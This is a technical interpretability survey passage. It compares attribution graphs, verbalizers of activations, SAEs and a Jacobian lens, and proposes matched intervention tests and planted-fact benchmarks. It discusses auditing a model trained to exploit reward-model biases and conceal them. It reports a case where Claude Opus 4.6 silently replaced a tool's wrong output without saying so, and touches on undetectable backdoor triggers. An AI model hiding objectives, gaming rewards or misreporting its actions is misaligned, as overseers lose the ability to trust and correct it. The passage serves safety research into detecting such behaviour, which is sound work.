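These weights are judgements. To replace them with likelihood ratios, researchers would need to know how often each method supports false claims of a given kind, and how often both support the same false claim.

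## What disagreement can mean

When a graph and a verbalization disagree, often neither is wrong. They may describe different activations or make different types of claim, or one method may have been unable to express what the other showed. An analyst should check these possibilities, in that order, before asking which result is wrong. The early checks take little effort, and any of them can resolve the disagreement.

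### Same model, layer and token

In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025), Nainani, Watts and colleagues gave the first line of the carrot couplet to the chat version of Gemma-2-2B, which continued, "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." They counted the model as planning only if two conditions held: an earlier feature promoted a later word, and suppressing that feature changed the next word, changed at least one word in between and removed the later word from the output. Nothing in Gemma's run met both conditions. The features that promoted "habit" affected the output only when the model was about to write the word. Gemma seems to have improvised by combining features for sounds with features for compulsion ("had to grab").

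A verbalization of Claude's activations that mentions a planned rhyme doesn't conflict with a Gemma attribution graph that shows no plan, because the two describe different models. Some of the difference could also come from the methods, since Nainani and colleagues used sparse autoencoders instead of a cross-layer transcoder.

The choice of layer can hide a disagreement as well as create one. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues audited the version of Claude 3.5 Haiku trained to exploit supposed flaws in reward models, only explanations from the NLA at the earlier layer mentioned reward-model bias, while those from later NLAs mentioned individual habits. An SAE at the earlier layer had features only for individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes. An analyst who compared this SAE with one of the later NLAs would see agreement and miss the difference between the two methods at the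 earlier layer.

The NLA and the SAE can also disagree simply because they were read at different tokens. The NLA's mentions of reward-model bias, for example, were most common at the marker that opens the assistant's turn, so they might not match an SAE reading from the middle of a recipe.

### Encoded but not used

A claim about what an activation encodes can't contradict a claim about what the model uses. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Anthropic, July 2026) contains an unusually clear example. The paper introduces the Jacobian lens, a method that turns an activation into a ranked list of single tokens, mostly words or parts of words.

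To build the lens, the researchers measured how a small change to the residual stream at one layer would change the final layer, at the same position and at later ones. They averaged these effects over a thousand prompts, which gives one matrix for each layer:

```
J_ℓ      =  average over prompts and positions of   ∂h_final / ∂h_ℓ

lens(h)  =  softmax( W · norm( J_ℓ · h ) )
```

Here h is an activation at layer ℓ, and W is the model's last step, which turns the final residual stream into a score for every token. The top words are those that the activation would, on average, make the model more likely to produce now or later. Averaging separates what the model is generally ready to produce from what it happens to produce in one context. Replacing J_ℓ with the identity matrix gives the logit lens.

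The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 short passages whose language was obvious but never stated. For a Spanish passage, "Spanish" ranked near the top of the lens output whether the model had to name the language, name a famous author who wrote in it, continue the passage or identify a sentence in another language. They then swapped the lens direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French". The model now called the language French and named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and identified the foreign sentence. Results were similar across eight passages.

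Suppose a verbalization made during the continuation task mentions Spanish, but a graph for the next word shows no effect from the verbalized representation. Both can be right, because the model must use some information about the language to write Spanish but doesn't depend on the form of that information that the lens picks up.

### What the dictionary could express

A method's failure to show something counts against a claim only if the method could have shown it. Frozen attention and gaps in the dictionary both limit what a graph can show. The auditing test is a good example of a dictionary gap because researchers had planted the answer.

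Marks and colleagues had trained the model on documents about an invented Oxford paper, which listed 52 biases supposedly shared by all reward models. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of them and to hide this. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their NLA and SAE on general text that did not include these documents. An automated auditor, Claude Sonnet 4.6, then investigated the model with different sets of tools. To succeed, its report had to establish that the model knew of the biases as a documented flaw in reward models, not just list odd habits.

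| Training data the auditor could search | Effect of adding the NLA | Effect of adding the SAE |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | The auditor could find the root cause, which earlier tools had not reliably allowed | No reliable improvement |
| Pretraining text only, including the invented documents | No benefit, because a text search already worked well | No reliable improvement |
| All training data | Higher success rate | No reliable improvement |

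Auditors did better with only the pretraining text than with all the data. They tended to search the later training stages when they had all the data, because they expected the cause to be there.

The NLA was mainly useful for linking reward-model bias to a habit the auditor had already noticed. It did not significantly increase the number of habits the auditor found. The SAE and the NLA therefore gave true descriptions at different levels and didn't conflict.

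The SAE's training data probably explains the gap. In an earlier study of this model, Bricken and colleagues found that auditors could succeed with an SAE trained on text that included the invented documents, but failed with one trained without them. The NLA may also have drawn on knowledge in its verbalizer's weights.

The Jacobian lens helps to separate these explanations. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports a test on the same kind of altered model. "Reward" and "bias" were among the lens's top 25 words at the start of the model's responses, but neither appeared for a comparison model without the hidden objective. The lens applies a fixed matrix at each layer, so it can't elaborate on a theme as a verbalizer can. The idea was therefore probably present in the activations, and the SAE missed it.

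"Reward" and "bias" also appeared when the prompt was "What is 17 times 23?" This suggests that the model represents its hidden objective all the time, so finding that objective in a verbalization of the model's activations on a recipe doesn't show that it caused the model to include chocolate.

In the Claude Mythos Preview case, the verbalizations mentioned a grader but the SAE features did not, and Anthropic suspected that the SAE was too small. The auditing test makes that explanation more plausible, because an SAE missed a connecting idea of this kind there too. The test doesn't confirm the explanation, because nobody had planted thoughts of a grader in Mythos Preview.

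### Planning in small models

A disagreement might also arise because some computations can't be seen in the residual stream at all. *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (Jacopin, 2026; corrected July 2026) reports something close to this. Jacopin tried to replicate the rhyme-planning result on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. Six methods of redirecting Gemma's rhyme failed, but steering with CLT features succeeded, and Jacopin concluded that planning was invisible to the six "residual stream" methods.

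If planning were invisible in the residual stream, we would expect a verbalizer to miss it, because a verbalizer also reads the residual stream. But all six methods were attempts to steer the model, and none was a verbalizer. Failing to steer with a representation doesn't show that it can't be read. According to the paper's appendix, four of the methods injected CLT features, selected in ways that turned out not to work. Of the other two, one used the average difference between activations from two rhyme groups, and the other used a whole activation copied from another prompt.

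The successful test also differed from the failed ones in two important ways, both of which Jacopin acknowledges:

| | The six failed methods | The successful CLT test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Intervention | Inject the new rhyme | Suppress the natural rhyme's features and inject the new one |
| Measure of success | The new word becomes the model's top prediction | The new word's probability rises, with its peak at one position |

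The CLT test would have looked much worse by the stricter measure. Jacopin used the smaller of two Gemma CLTs to test 136 combinations of a prompt and a new rhyme. The new word reached a probability of at least 10% in only nine of them, and its median probability was below one in a hundred million.

Jacopin made a fairer comparison by using the same kind of steering on a fact, injecting the difference between activations for France and Germany. This gave "Berlin" a 39.3% probability in place of "Paris", while none of 20 rhyme groups reached 0.5%. In this setup, a rhyme was harder to redirect than a fact. But Jim Maar and colleagues have shifted rhymes with steering vectors of this kind, and Jacopin's July revision limits the claim about CLTs to the six methods tested.

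It is also doubtful that the successful test found planning. In the main example, the prompt stops just before the rhyme word. Injecting an "around" feature at the last position raised the probability of "around" from about five in a hundred million to 46%, and injecting it anywhere else had almost no effect. Jacopin had selected the feature because its decoder vector points towards "around", so injecting it may simply have promoted that word as the next output. The same intervention had no effect at the line break, where Claude 3.5 Haiku's plan had appeared. This result fits Nainani and colleagues' conclusion that Gemma improvises.

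The Jacobian lens can find a planned rhyme in the residual stream without a CLT. Given the line "The soldier marched into the night," Claude Sonnet 4.5 ended the second line with "the coming fight", and "fight" was already near the top of the lens at the start of that line. When the researchers swapped "fight" for "light", the model wrote "morning light" instead. The word before the rhyme also changed, from "coming" to "morning", as one would expect if the model was writing towards a chosen ending.

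If an attribution graph of a large model shows a plan and the verbalization doesn't, it is more likely that the verbalizer left the plan out, or that the analyst read the wrong layer or token, than that the residual stream lacks the plan.

### What words can't capture

Some content may be hard to put into words. The workspace researchers define the J-space as the part of an activation that is a weighted sum of a few lens directions, typically no more than 25, with no negative weights. The J-space never accounted for more than 10% of the variance in activations. Anthropic's summary for general readers, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), describes it as less than a tenth of the model's internal activity.

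NLAs reach an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8, so a verbalization can capture much more of an activation than the lens's 10%. One reason for the difference is that each lens direction stands for a single token. "Prompt injection", for example, has no direction of its own and appears as two separate words. An NLA can write nearly 500 tokens, and its reconstructor isn't restricted to sums of 25 fixed directions.

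The other reason is that a text can contain enough information to rebuild something it never mentions. The workspace researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 passages with lines of roughly equal length. It continued them with line breaks at about the right column, so it must have tracked line length. Yet no numbers appeared in the lens, and a swap that turned counts in the forties into counts in the sixties didn't move the line break. When the researchers asked how long a line was, numbers appeared in the lens and the model answered 46. The same swap now changed its answer to 65.

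Suppose an NLA's text quotes one of these lines. The reconstructor could work out the line's length from the quotation and rebuild that part of the activation, even though the text contains no claim that the line is 46 characters long. FVE can therefore be high even when the text leaves much of the activation's content unstated. An attribution graph could contain a feature for the line's length, because a CLT's features don't have to correspond to words.

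The two percentages also have different baselines, so subtracting one from the other would be meaningless. The workspace figure counts only the variance explained beyond what the same number of random directions would explain, while FVE judges a reconstruction against the average activation as a baseline.

The J-space can still affect a model's answers far more than its share of the variance suggests. The researchers took vectors representing whole concepts and split each into the part inside the J-space, typically 6–7% of the vector's variance, and the rest. They asked the model to think of an item in a category, then swapped that item for another before the model answered. When they swapped only the J-space parts, the new item reached the model's top five answers in 59% of trials. When they swapped only the rest, it did so in 5%, even though they had scaled both changes to the same size.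 An NLA with a high FVE could therefore omit the J-space part.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues raise a more worrying possibility about backdoors, which are behaviours that a model shows only when its input contains a particular trigger. The model may be unable to describe the trigger, even if mechanistic methods can detect it. They aren't sure that an NLA would find such a trigger, because a verbalizer that starts as a copy of the model might have the same blind spot. They call the concern speculative and say it doesn't seem to have hindered their audits so far.

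Verbalizers could also, in principle, read information that a model stores in a nonlinear form, which SAEs and linear probes can miss because they look for directions.

### When two accounts both fit

Two explanations can still disagree after all these checks without either being wrong. In statistics, a quantity is identifiable if the data and assumptions allow only one value for it. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) found in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* that explanations of neural networks often aren't identifiable in this sense.

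In one experiment they trained a network to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each, so they could list the possible explanations and test them. They used two strategies:

- **Find the parts, then interpret them.** They looked for parts of the network that gave the right outputs on their own, then for logic gates that matched the neurons in each part.
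- **Choose an algorithm, then find it.** They looked for groups of neurons that matched an algorithm's intermediate steps. A match counted only if changing a step had the same effect in the network as in the algorithm.

Both strategies gave several perfect answers. Many parts of the network computed XOR without error, and a single part could have more than one valid interpretation. Two different algorithms also passed the second test, each in several places. Causal tests therefore don't guarantee a unique explanation, even when researchers can run all of them.

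*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) includes a simpler case. An input X is either 0 or 1. Two internal units, A and B, both copy it, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1:

```
A = X        B = X        Y = A or B
```

If a researcher sets B to 0, A still produces the right output, and if they set A to 0, B does, so "the model uses A" and "the model uses B" fit equally well. Preferring the smallest explanation doesn't help, because both are the same size, and it also excludes the correct account, in which the model uses both. The researcher can rule out both incomplete accounts by changing one unit at a time. If they set A to 1 while X is 0, the model outputs 1, but an account without A predicts 0. The same test on B rules out the account without B.

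A language model could similarly have two routes to "Austin" for the Dallas prompt, one through Texas and one directly from Dallas. If either route were enough on its own, a graph from a CLT that skips steps might show only the direct route, while an analyst who read "Texas" in the verbalizations might infer only the route through Texas. Both accounts would predict "Austin", but each would omit one of the routes.

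It isn't clear how common this is in real language models. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of selected groups of neurons in models from three families. Alternative explanations were common when a model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found different circuits performing the same function in Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. It leaves open whether the same is true of circuits made of features, which are what attribution graphs show. The circuits in *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026), by contrast, were not interchangeable in function.

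The choice of test can also produce a conflict. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, setting neurons to zero led to completely different conclusions about them than replacing their values with values from other inputs. If two teams disagree about whether a model uses a concept, they should first check that they removed the concept in the same way.

Some explanations that seem to conflict differ only in their level of detail. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) shows that a circuit can have several faithful interpretations at different levels of abstraction. For example, the statement "The model works out the state first" and a list of twenty features that do so can both be right. Méloux and colleagues don't count such pairs as incompatible, because they compare only explanations with the same goal and the same way of simplifying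 the network.

Whether an explanation of a model needs to be unique depends on its use. Someone who only wants to predict or control the model can use any explanation that works for that purpose. Uniqueness matters more to someone who wants to know whether the model recognized a test before it answered, because two explanations could predict the same answer but differ on whether the model recognized the test.

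### Finding the error

Even a conflict that seems direct can depend on what a word means. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes a transcript that closely resembles the 491 case, in which Claude Opus 4.6 replaced a tool's wrong output with the right value and didn't mention it. The lens showed "hiding" at the tool call, before the output came back, and "secret" immediately after the wrong output. That seems to conflict with the NLA texts, in which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found no references to deception before the misreported answer.

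The model is the same, both claims concern encoded content, and both methods can express secrecy. The layers may differ, because the lens covers many layers and the NLA reads one. But "secret" isn't the same claim as "the model intends to deceive". The workspace researchers attribute "hiding" to the system prompt, which presented tool calls as private, and "secret" could have the same source. One could test this by rerunning the transcript with a system prompt that doesn't mention privacy. If both words disappeared from the lens and the model still misreported the result, the words would be poor evidence of a plan to deceive.

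When a contradiction remains, each method's usual weaknesses suggest where to look first. If a verbalization doesn't support a claim, that may be only weak evidence against the claim, since in the earlier example with a shared cue, claims that only the graph supported were 72% likely to be true.

| Pattern | Likely causes | Next check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The verbalization gives a specific name or number, and the graph has a different one or only a broad feature | The verbalizer invented the detail, or the feature's label is wrong | Check the prompt, sample more texts at nearby tokens and test the label on new inputs |
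| The verbalization names a general motive, and the graph shows single behaviours or nothing related | The dictionary has no such feature, the motive doesn't affect this output, or the verbalizer drew on its own weights | Apply a probe or the Jacobian lens to the same activation, and to a model without the motive |
| The graph contains a feature that affects the output, and the verbalization never mentions it | The verbalizer left it out, the analyst read the wrong layer or token, or the content is hard to put into words | Read nearby layers and tokens, then try a probe |
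| The verbalization mentions an intermediate step, and the graph goes straight to the answer | The CLT skipped the step, the model encodes it without using it, or the verbalizer inferred it | Build a PLT graph, then change the step in the original model |
| The two accounts trace the answer to different earlier words | The graph treats attention as fixed, and the verbalizer can't see where content came from | Change one source at a time in the prompt, and examine the attention heads involved |
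| One reading suggests deception or secrecy, and the other doesn't | The word reflects the prompt's wording, or the readings come from different tokens | Remove the suggestive wording and repeat both readings at the same token |
| Both accounts give a full route, and both predict the output | The model has more than one sufficient route, or the accounts differ only in detail | Change one component at a time, looking for a case where the accounts predict different outputs |

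## Using interventions to check both readings

If a graph and a verbalization both point to "rabbit", each should also suggest an intervention that would make the model write something else. Researchers can then test whether it does. A change in the output supports a reading only if it happened for the reason the reading gives, and showing this is most of the difficulty.

### Suppressing and boosting features

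If an attribution graph has an arrow from "rabbit" features to "say rabbit" features, suppressing the first group should weaken the second and make "rabbit" a less likely output. Lindsey and colleagues suppress features by setting them to a negative multiple of their original value, because setting them to zero often changes the output too little. Boosting features can require an even larger change. To make the model give synonyms instead of antonyms, they set the synonym features to six times their value on a real request for a synonym, though the model switched at about four times. Researchers probably need such large changes because the chosen features are only part of the mechanism. But these changes also put the model in a state it would seldom reach by itself.

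A CLT feature writes to several layers, so the researchers choose a last layer for the intervention and hold the MLP outputs at their altered values up to that layer. Before that layer, the effects on other features automatically match the graph's direct effects, so confirming them shows nothing about the model. Only the effects after that layer, especially the effect on the output, are informative. Lindsey and colleagues fixed their labels and supernodes before measuring any effects, so they could not relabel a feature to fit a result. However, Anthropic's researchers typically try several ranges of layers and use the one with the largest effect, so the effect sizes they report are best cases.

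### The planned rhyme

For the carrot couplet, Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "rabbit" and "habit" features and injected a "green" feature from another poem. They tried this at each token, and it affected the last word only when applied at the line break. If the "green" feature just promoted "green" as the next word, the intervention should have worked best just before the end of the line. Suppressing the "rabbit" features alone also changed the words in the middle of the line, which now led up to "habit".

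The researchers then injected a representation of "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in 25 other poems, and the model ended its next line with the injected word in 70% of cases. In one poem, the first line ended in "light", and with "green" injected the second line ended in "verdant green", which doesn't rhyme. This shows that a word represented at the line break can determine how the next line ends. It doesn't show what the model did in the original run, where nothing had activated "green". The suppression results are better evidence for that, because suppression removed a representation that was already active.

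### Editing a verbalization

Unlike an attribution graph, a verbalization has no arrows showing what influences what, so analysts have to predict the effect of an intervention themselves. The verbalization may not help much. Bazzani and Mossing cite a finding that NLAs and several other methods of reading activations were no better than the transcript alone for predicting whether editing the prompt would change a model's behaviour.

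The usual test is to rewrite one claim in the text and predict that the output will change to fit. With R for the reconstructor and h for the model's own activation:

```
Δ  =  R(edited text) − R(original text)

h  →  h + α · ‖h‖ · Δ / ‖Δ‖
```

The subtraction cancels any error the reconstructor makes on both texts. α sets the size of the push as a fraction of the activation's length.

Because Δ is divided by its norm, small and large edits produce steering steps of the same size for a given α. If the two reconstructions have length 1 and a cosine similarity of 0.95, the distance between them is √(2 × 0.05), or about 0.32. Steering with an α of 0.5 then moves the activation about 1.6 times as far as the edit moved the reconstruction.

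For the couplet, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" throughout the text, and added the resulting vector at the line break. At an α of 0.5 or more, Claude Opus 4.6 stopped ending the line with "rabbit". "Mouse" and "house" became the most common endings and were about equally frequent. One such line was "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". But the researchers put the success rate at only about 50%, and some lines were odd, such as one ending "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

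Neither "mouse" nor "house" rhymes with "grab it". The vector may therefore have changed a plan, or it may just have made the model more likely to write words that were in the edited text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge the second possibility. One could test for it as Lindsey and colleagues did, by adding the same vector at other tokens.

They also tried direct patching, which replaces the activation instead of pushing it:

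```
h  →  ‖h‖ · R(edited text) / ‖R(edited text)‖
```

This had no effect on Opus 4.6. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, it consistently produced "mouse" when the researchers used an NLA trained at the layer where the earlier work had located the plan. They suggest that the plan in Opus 4.6 may matter most at a different layer or be spread over several tokens, or that the reconstruction may preserve it poorly. The first explanation fits how transformers work, because a patch at one layer leaves the lower layers at the line break unchanged, and information about "rabbit" can still reach later tokens from those layers.

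In Opus 4.6, a complete activation made from a text about a mouse didn't change the rhyme, which weakens the case for a plan at that layer and token. The successful intervention in Haiku is the closest published result to a comparison of the two methods, because the features and the edited text both changed the last word when applied at the same line break in the same model. But the two interventions were of different kinds, pushed towards different words, and had no common scale.

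### From reward to penalty

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues designed a second experiment in which the edited text didn't contain the predicted output. They asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, while a line of code in the system prompt rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. Without the system prompt, it always gave an odd number.

According to the verbalizations, even numbers earned a reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in five verbalizations of the last token of the reward rule, averaged the five difference vectors, and added the average at that token. They did this ten times with new verbalizations. This produced more odd answers than adding a random vector did, and every answer was still a number. The edit didn't mention odd numbers or any particular number, so it can't have worked just by promoting words from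 the text.

Another explanation is that the edit simply garbled the reward rule, which would also produce more odd numbers because they are the model's default. A random vector is a weak check on this, because it may damage the rule less than an edit aimed at the words describing it. A better control would change "reward" to something irrelevant, such as "password". An even better test would reverse the experiment, using a rule that penalizes even numbers and an edit from "penalty" to "reward". If even answers then appeared, against both the request and the default, damage to the rule couldn't explain them.

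The behaviour is also fragile. The share of even answers depends on the size of the reward, small details of the prompt and the numerics of the computation. The researchers regard the setup as a toy case and could not reproduce it on Anthropic's public API.

### Edits in opposite directions

An intervention that merely damages the model is less likely to pass a test that requires shifting its behavior in two opposite directions. In *VERS*, Vitenko (2026) trained an NLA for Qwen3-1.7B, a small model that writes out its reasoning before answering. The NLA's verbalizations usually end by predicting what comes next. Vitenko replaced that ending with one of two fixed predictions, either that the model would continue its solution or that it would stop to double-check, and inserted the resulting vector once, at a paragraph break, with α = 0.25.

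| How often the next paragraph expressed doubt | Nothing added | "Doubt" edit | "Continue" edit | Random vector of the same length |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Where the model had originally continued | 8.8% | 35.1% | 6.5% | 6.5% |
| Where it had originally written "Wait" | 96.5% | 96.7% | 74.2% | 94.1% |

Each edit changed the output in the predicted direction where the output could still move that way, and the random vector had a much smaller effect. When the model already continued without an edit, the "continue" edit did exactly as well as the random vector, so that comparison is not evidence that the edit works.

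Vitenko kept the edit strength α small because at larger values even the control edits suppressed doubt. A large α would have made the "continue" edit look more successful, but the result would have been weaker evidence that the edit's content caused the effect.

An edit that works once doesn't always work when it is applied repeatedly. Vitenko averaged the "continue" vectors from 35 places in one solution and added the average at paragraph breaks throughout new solutions. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, this shortened the model's output by 45.8% and lowered its accuracy by 0.82 percentage points. Random vectors of the same strength didn't shorten the output. Reversing the averaged vector made the model express more doubt, but a vector averaged from the "doubt" edits did not, even though a single "doubt" edit had worked.

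These results also show that a successful edit is little evidence that the rest of a verbalization is accurate. The NLA's FVE was only 0.30 on reasoning text, compared with 0.63 on web and chat text. One verbalization correctly described the model as having found a contradiction, but quoted a sentence that did not appear in the model's reasoning. The edit left that quotation in both versions, so it did not test whether the quotation was accurate.

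Vitenko didn't test whether hand-written text would have worked as well as the verbalizer's. This matters because the reconstructor's only input is text. If someone who had never seen the activation wrote a paragraph about a rabbit, changed the rabbit to a mouse and got the same steering vector, that would show that the reconstructor can turn words into useful vectors, but it wouldn't be evidence that the verbalizer had read "rabbit" from the activation.

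### The wrong vector works too

In tests of NLAs on competition mathematics, one edit seemed to correct Gemma-3-27B's mistaken answer of 561. The researchers replaced the verbalization's mentions of pseudoprimes and Carmichael numbers with powers of two that have composite neighbours, then added the difference vector, and Gemma gave the right answer, 6. On another problem, an edit changed the first token of the answer, but the full answer was still wrong.

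They then tried 65 problems that looked suitable for this kind of correction. The vector made for the problem corrected the answer in 11 cases. A vector made for a different problem, chosen at random, corrected it in 10. Using the same correction for chance as for matching claims:

```
(11/65 − 10/65) / (1 − 10/65)  =  0.02
```

The edits' content therefore explains almost none of the success. The vectors mostly pointed in different directions, so they didn't share a general "fix the mistake" direction either. Disturbing the activation was often enough to make Gemma answer correctly. Disturbances could also change Llama-3.3-70B's answer, but never to the correct one in these experiments.

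An intervention is better evidence when merely disturbing the model would seldom produce the predicted output. A model may already be close to giving the right answer to an easy problem, just as an odd number was the default in the reward experiment. It is much less likely to end a line about a carrot with "mouse" by accident.

### What a success shows

An intervention that beats good controls shows that the direction can affect the output at that layer and token, but not that the model used the direction in the original run. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes*, note that patching part of an activation can work through "dormant pathways", routes through the model that play no part in its normal behaviour.

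An analyst can test whether the model uses some content by removing it instead of swapping it, keeping the change within the content's natural size. Setting the "rabbit" features to zero tests whether the model needed them. With a verbalization, the analyst can delete every mention of the rabbit and add the unscaled difference between the edited and original reconstructions to the activation. If "rabbit" becomes less likely, the model probably relied on that content. Otherwise, it may have had another way to produce the word.

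Researchers can also use interventions to test a verbalizer, by adding known content to the model and checking whether the text mentions it. Bazzani and Mossing injected 58 concepts at layer 12 of Qwen3-8B. Their ordinary NLA, trained on layer 24, reported the concepts more reliably when it read layer 12 or 18. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues steered Opus 4.6 towards or away from awareness of being tested, a steering vector a tenth as long as a typical activation was enough to change the verbalizations. These tests measure sensitivity to added content, but natural content may be weaker or take another form.

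### A matched test

No published experiment has used both methods to predict the same change in output and then tested the predictions on equal terms. One could do this with a new couplet for which both readings at the line break indicate the same word.

1. **Agree on the prediction.** Choose a replacement word, and predict that it will end the line more often if the content at this layer and token changes.
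2. **Make a vector from the graph.** Suppress the features for the old word and boost those for the new one in the layers up to the chosen one. Record how the residual stream changes at the chosen layer and token.
3. **Make a vector from the verbalization.** Swap the words in the text and subtract the two reconstructions.
4. **Add each vector in a separate run.** Use the same layer, token and length, and measure how much more often the new word ends the line.
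5. **Repeat with controls.** Use ten random directions and, for each method, nine directions made in the same way for unrelated words.

A method passes on a prompt if its vector has a larger effect than all 19 controls. A vector no better than the controls would pass about one time in 20. The intervention strength should be chosen using other prompts, so that nobody can pick the value that makes one method look best.

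Random directions alone are too weak a control. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026), a study of how models represent the language they write in, uses random vectors of matched length to rule out effects of general disturbance, and notes that these vectors are nearly at right angles to the direction under test. In a model with 2,048 numbers per activation, the typical cosine similarity is about 1/√2048, or 0.02. A random vector may therefore overlap little with most of the directions the model uses, while a vector for an unrelated word is more likely to overlap with some. In the mathematics evaluation, vectors from other problems exposed the apparent corrections. Making the same word swap in a hand-written paragraph is a further control for the verbalization.

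The size of two interventions can be matched in more than one way, and the choice can affect how closely their results agree. Zhang and colleagues used SAE features to transfer grammatical number between sentences, so that a model would prefer "are" to "is" or the reverse. They built each change in two ways and adjusted the second to match the first. The first version succeeded on 175 of 304 inputs. When they matched the lengths of the vectors, the second version failed on 11 of those 175 and succeeded on one other input. When they matched the overall change in the model's next-word probabilities, measured by KL divergence, both versions succeeded on the same inputs. But on 24 inputs about gender, matching lengths separately at each token gave the closest agreement.

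Equal length is the simpler rule for a test at one token. The analyst should then repeat the test with equal KL divergence and treat the result as unsettled if it changes. KL matching has its own drawback, since it sets the intervention's strength using the same output that the test scores.

| Graph vector | Verbalization vector | Interpretation | Next check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Passes | Passes | Both methods found a direction that can change the output as predicted | Compare the two directions: if they are nearly parallel, count them as one finding |
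| Passes | Fails | The graph's causal claim has support, but the text's claim could still be a correct reading of what is encoded | See whether the edit changed the reconstruction much, and try an NLA for another layer |
| Fails | Passes | The edited content can affect the output, and the graph's features may be incomplete or badly labelled | Try the hand-written paragraph, then look for missing features |
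| Fails | Fails | Neither causal claim has support at this layer and token | Try nearby layers and tokens before rejecting the claims |

An analyst who tests many prompts should report all four counts. Suppose that on 40 prompts both methods pass 18 times, only the graph passes 10 times, only the verbalization passes 4 times, and both fail 8 times. The methods agree on 26 prompts, or 65%, but on 8 of those both fail. The graph passes on 28 prompts and the verbalization on 22, while each would pass on about 2 by chance alone.

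On the 18 prompts where both methods pass, the analyst can then run the removal test with each. If swapping in a new word works but removing the old one has no effect, the methods have found a way to control the model but haven't shown how the model produced its original word.

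## Designing a comparison that could fail

In the published cases, whoever used the second method already knew what the first had found, and nobody wrote down beforehand what result would count against either reading. A small team can avoid both problems by using an open model and planting the answers itself.

### Open models with both tools

Few open models have public tools for both methods. Hanna and colleagues list the transcoders that work with circuit-tracer, and *gemma scope 2 4b it*, a model card, adds CLTs for two small Gemma models. The NLAs that Anthropic released are in a collection on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, *NLA Models*, by kitft. Another collection there, *NLA length penalty*, by syvb, contains NLAs for Qwen3-8B. Together, the lists looked like this in mid-2026:

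| Model | Public NLA | Public transcoders |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3 27B | Layer 41 | PLT |
| Gemma 3 12B | Layer 32 | PLT |
| Qwen3-8B | Layer 24 | PLT |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Layer 20 | None listed |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Layer 53 | None listed |
| Gemma 3 270M and 1B | None listed | PLT and CLT |
| Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B | None listed | PLT and CLT |
| GPT-OSS 20B | None listed | CLT |

Three models had both tools, but none had both an NLA and a CLT, so the comparison has to use PLT graphs. These suit the test fairly well because it depends on an intermediate step, which CLTs are more likely to skip.

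The Gemma 3 transcoders from *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) are skip-transcoders, which have an extra linear connection that carries part of a layer's effect past the features. The review by Lindsey, Nanda, McGrath and others found that in GPT-2 this connection improved reconstruction but not replacement scores. The team therefore shouldn't take a low reconstruction error as a sign of a good graph.

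Gemma 3 27B is convenient because Neuronpedia hosts its NLA and allows 120 requests an hour, each for up to 16 tokens. The hosted model is the standard instruction-tuned version, so the team needs the transcoders for that version, not the base model. To plant facts, the team also has to fine-tune the model and run the verbalizer on its own hardware, which takes less compute with Gemma 3 12B or Qwen3-8B.

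### Planting the answer

A known answer is of little use if a reader can work it out from the prompt. Denamganaï describes a benchmark by Blank and colleagues in which a model has to complete "The chemical symbol for the element with atomic number 26 is". The intermediate step, "iron", appears in neither the prompt nor the output. The benchmark keeps only questions the model answers correctly in over 80% of attempts with no written reasoning. These filters are sensible, but anyone who knows some chemistry can supply "iron", so if the word appears in a verbalization, it may not have come from the activation.

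With Dingeto's story templates, the team would know every answer exactly, but most of the details are stated in the text. The templates are therefore more useful for catching details a verbalizer invents than for showing that it reads activations.

Tools can look better than they are when they are tested on quirks trained into a model. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, point out that fine-tuning for a narrow quirk puts content into the activations that is unrelated to the prompt, such as a secret word. An auditor can find the quirk by looking for such content. When a behaviour arises naturally, its cause is usually something in the prompt, so it doesn't stand out.

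The review by Lindsey, Nanda, McGrath and others suggests teaching a model fake facts and checking whether interpretability methods can recover them. The team could do this by inventing 82 people and fine-tuning two copies of the model on short texts about them. In copy A, Ilse Tarn was born in Mexico, and in copy B, in Argentina. Both copies then complete this prompt with "Spanish":

> Ilse Tarn: the main language of this person's country of birth is

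Both copies have the same prompt and output, so a reader can't tell from the text which country the model represents internally. Other pairs also work, such as Egypt and Morocco when the answer is Arabic, or Kenya and Ghana for a question about the continent.

Each planted fact should link an invented person, such as Ilse Tarn, to a real country. The country should be real because the transcoders were trained before the planting and have no feature for an invented one. The person should be invented because the public verbalizer began as a copy of the original model, so its weights contain nothing about her. The verbalizer in the audit of the altered Claude 3.5 Haiku could draw on its own weights, but this one can't, so if it reliably names the right country, the information must come from the activation.

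Both tools were made for the original model, so they may work less well on the fine-tuned one. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that NLAs transfer well between fine-tuned versions of a model, but they didn't study this carefully. The team should check whether fine-tuning changes the NLA's FVE or the share of error nodes in the graphs. It should also train a probe on spare invented people to confirm that the activation at the last token of the name encodes the country.

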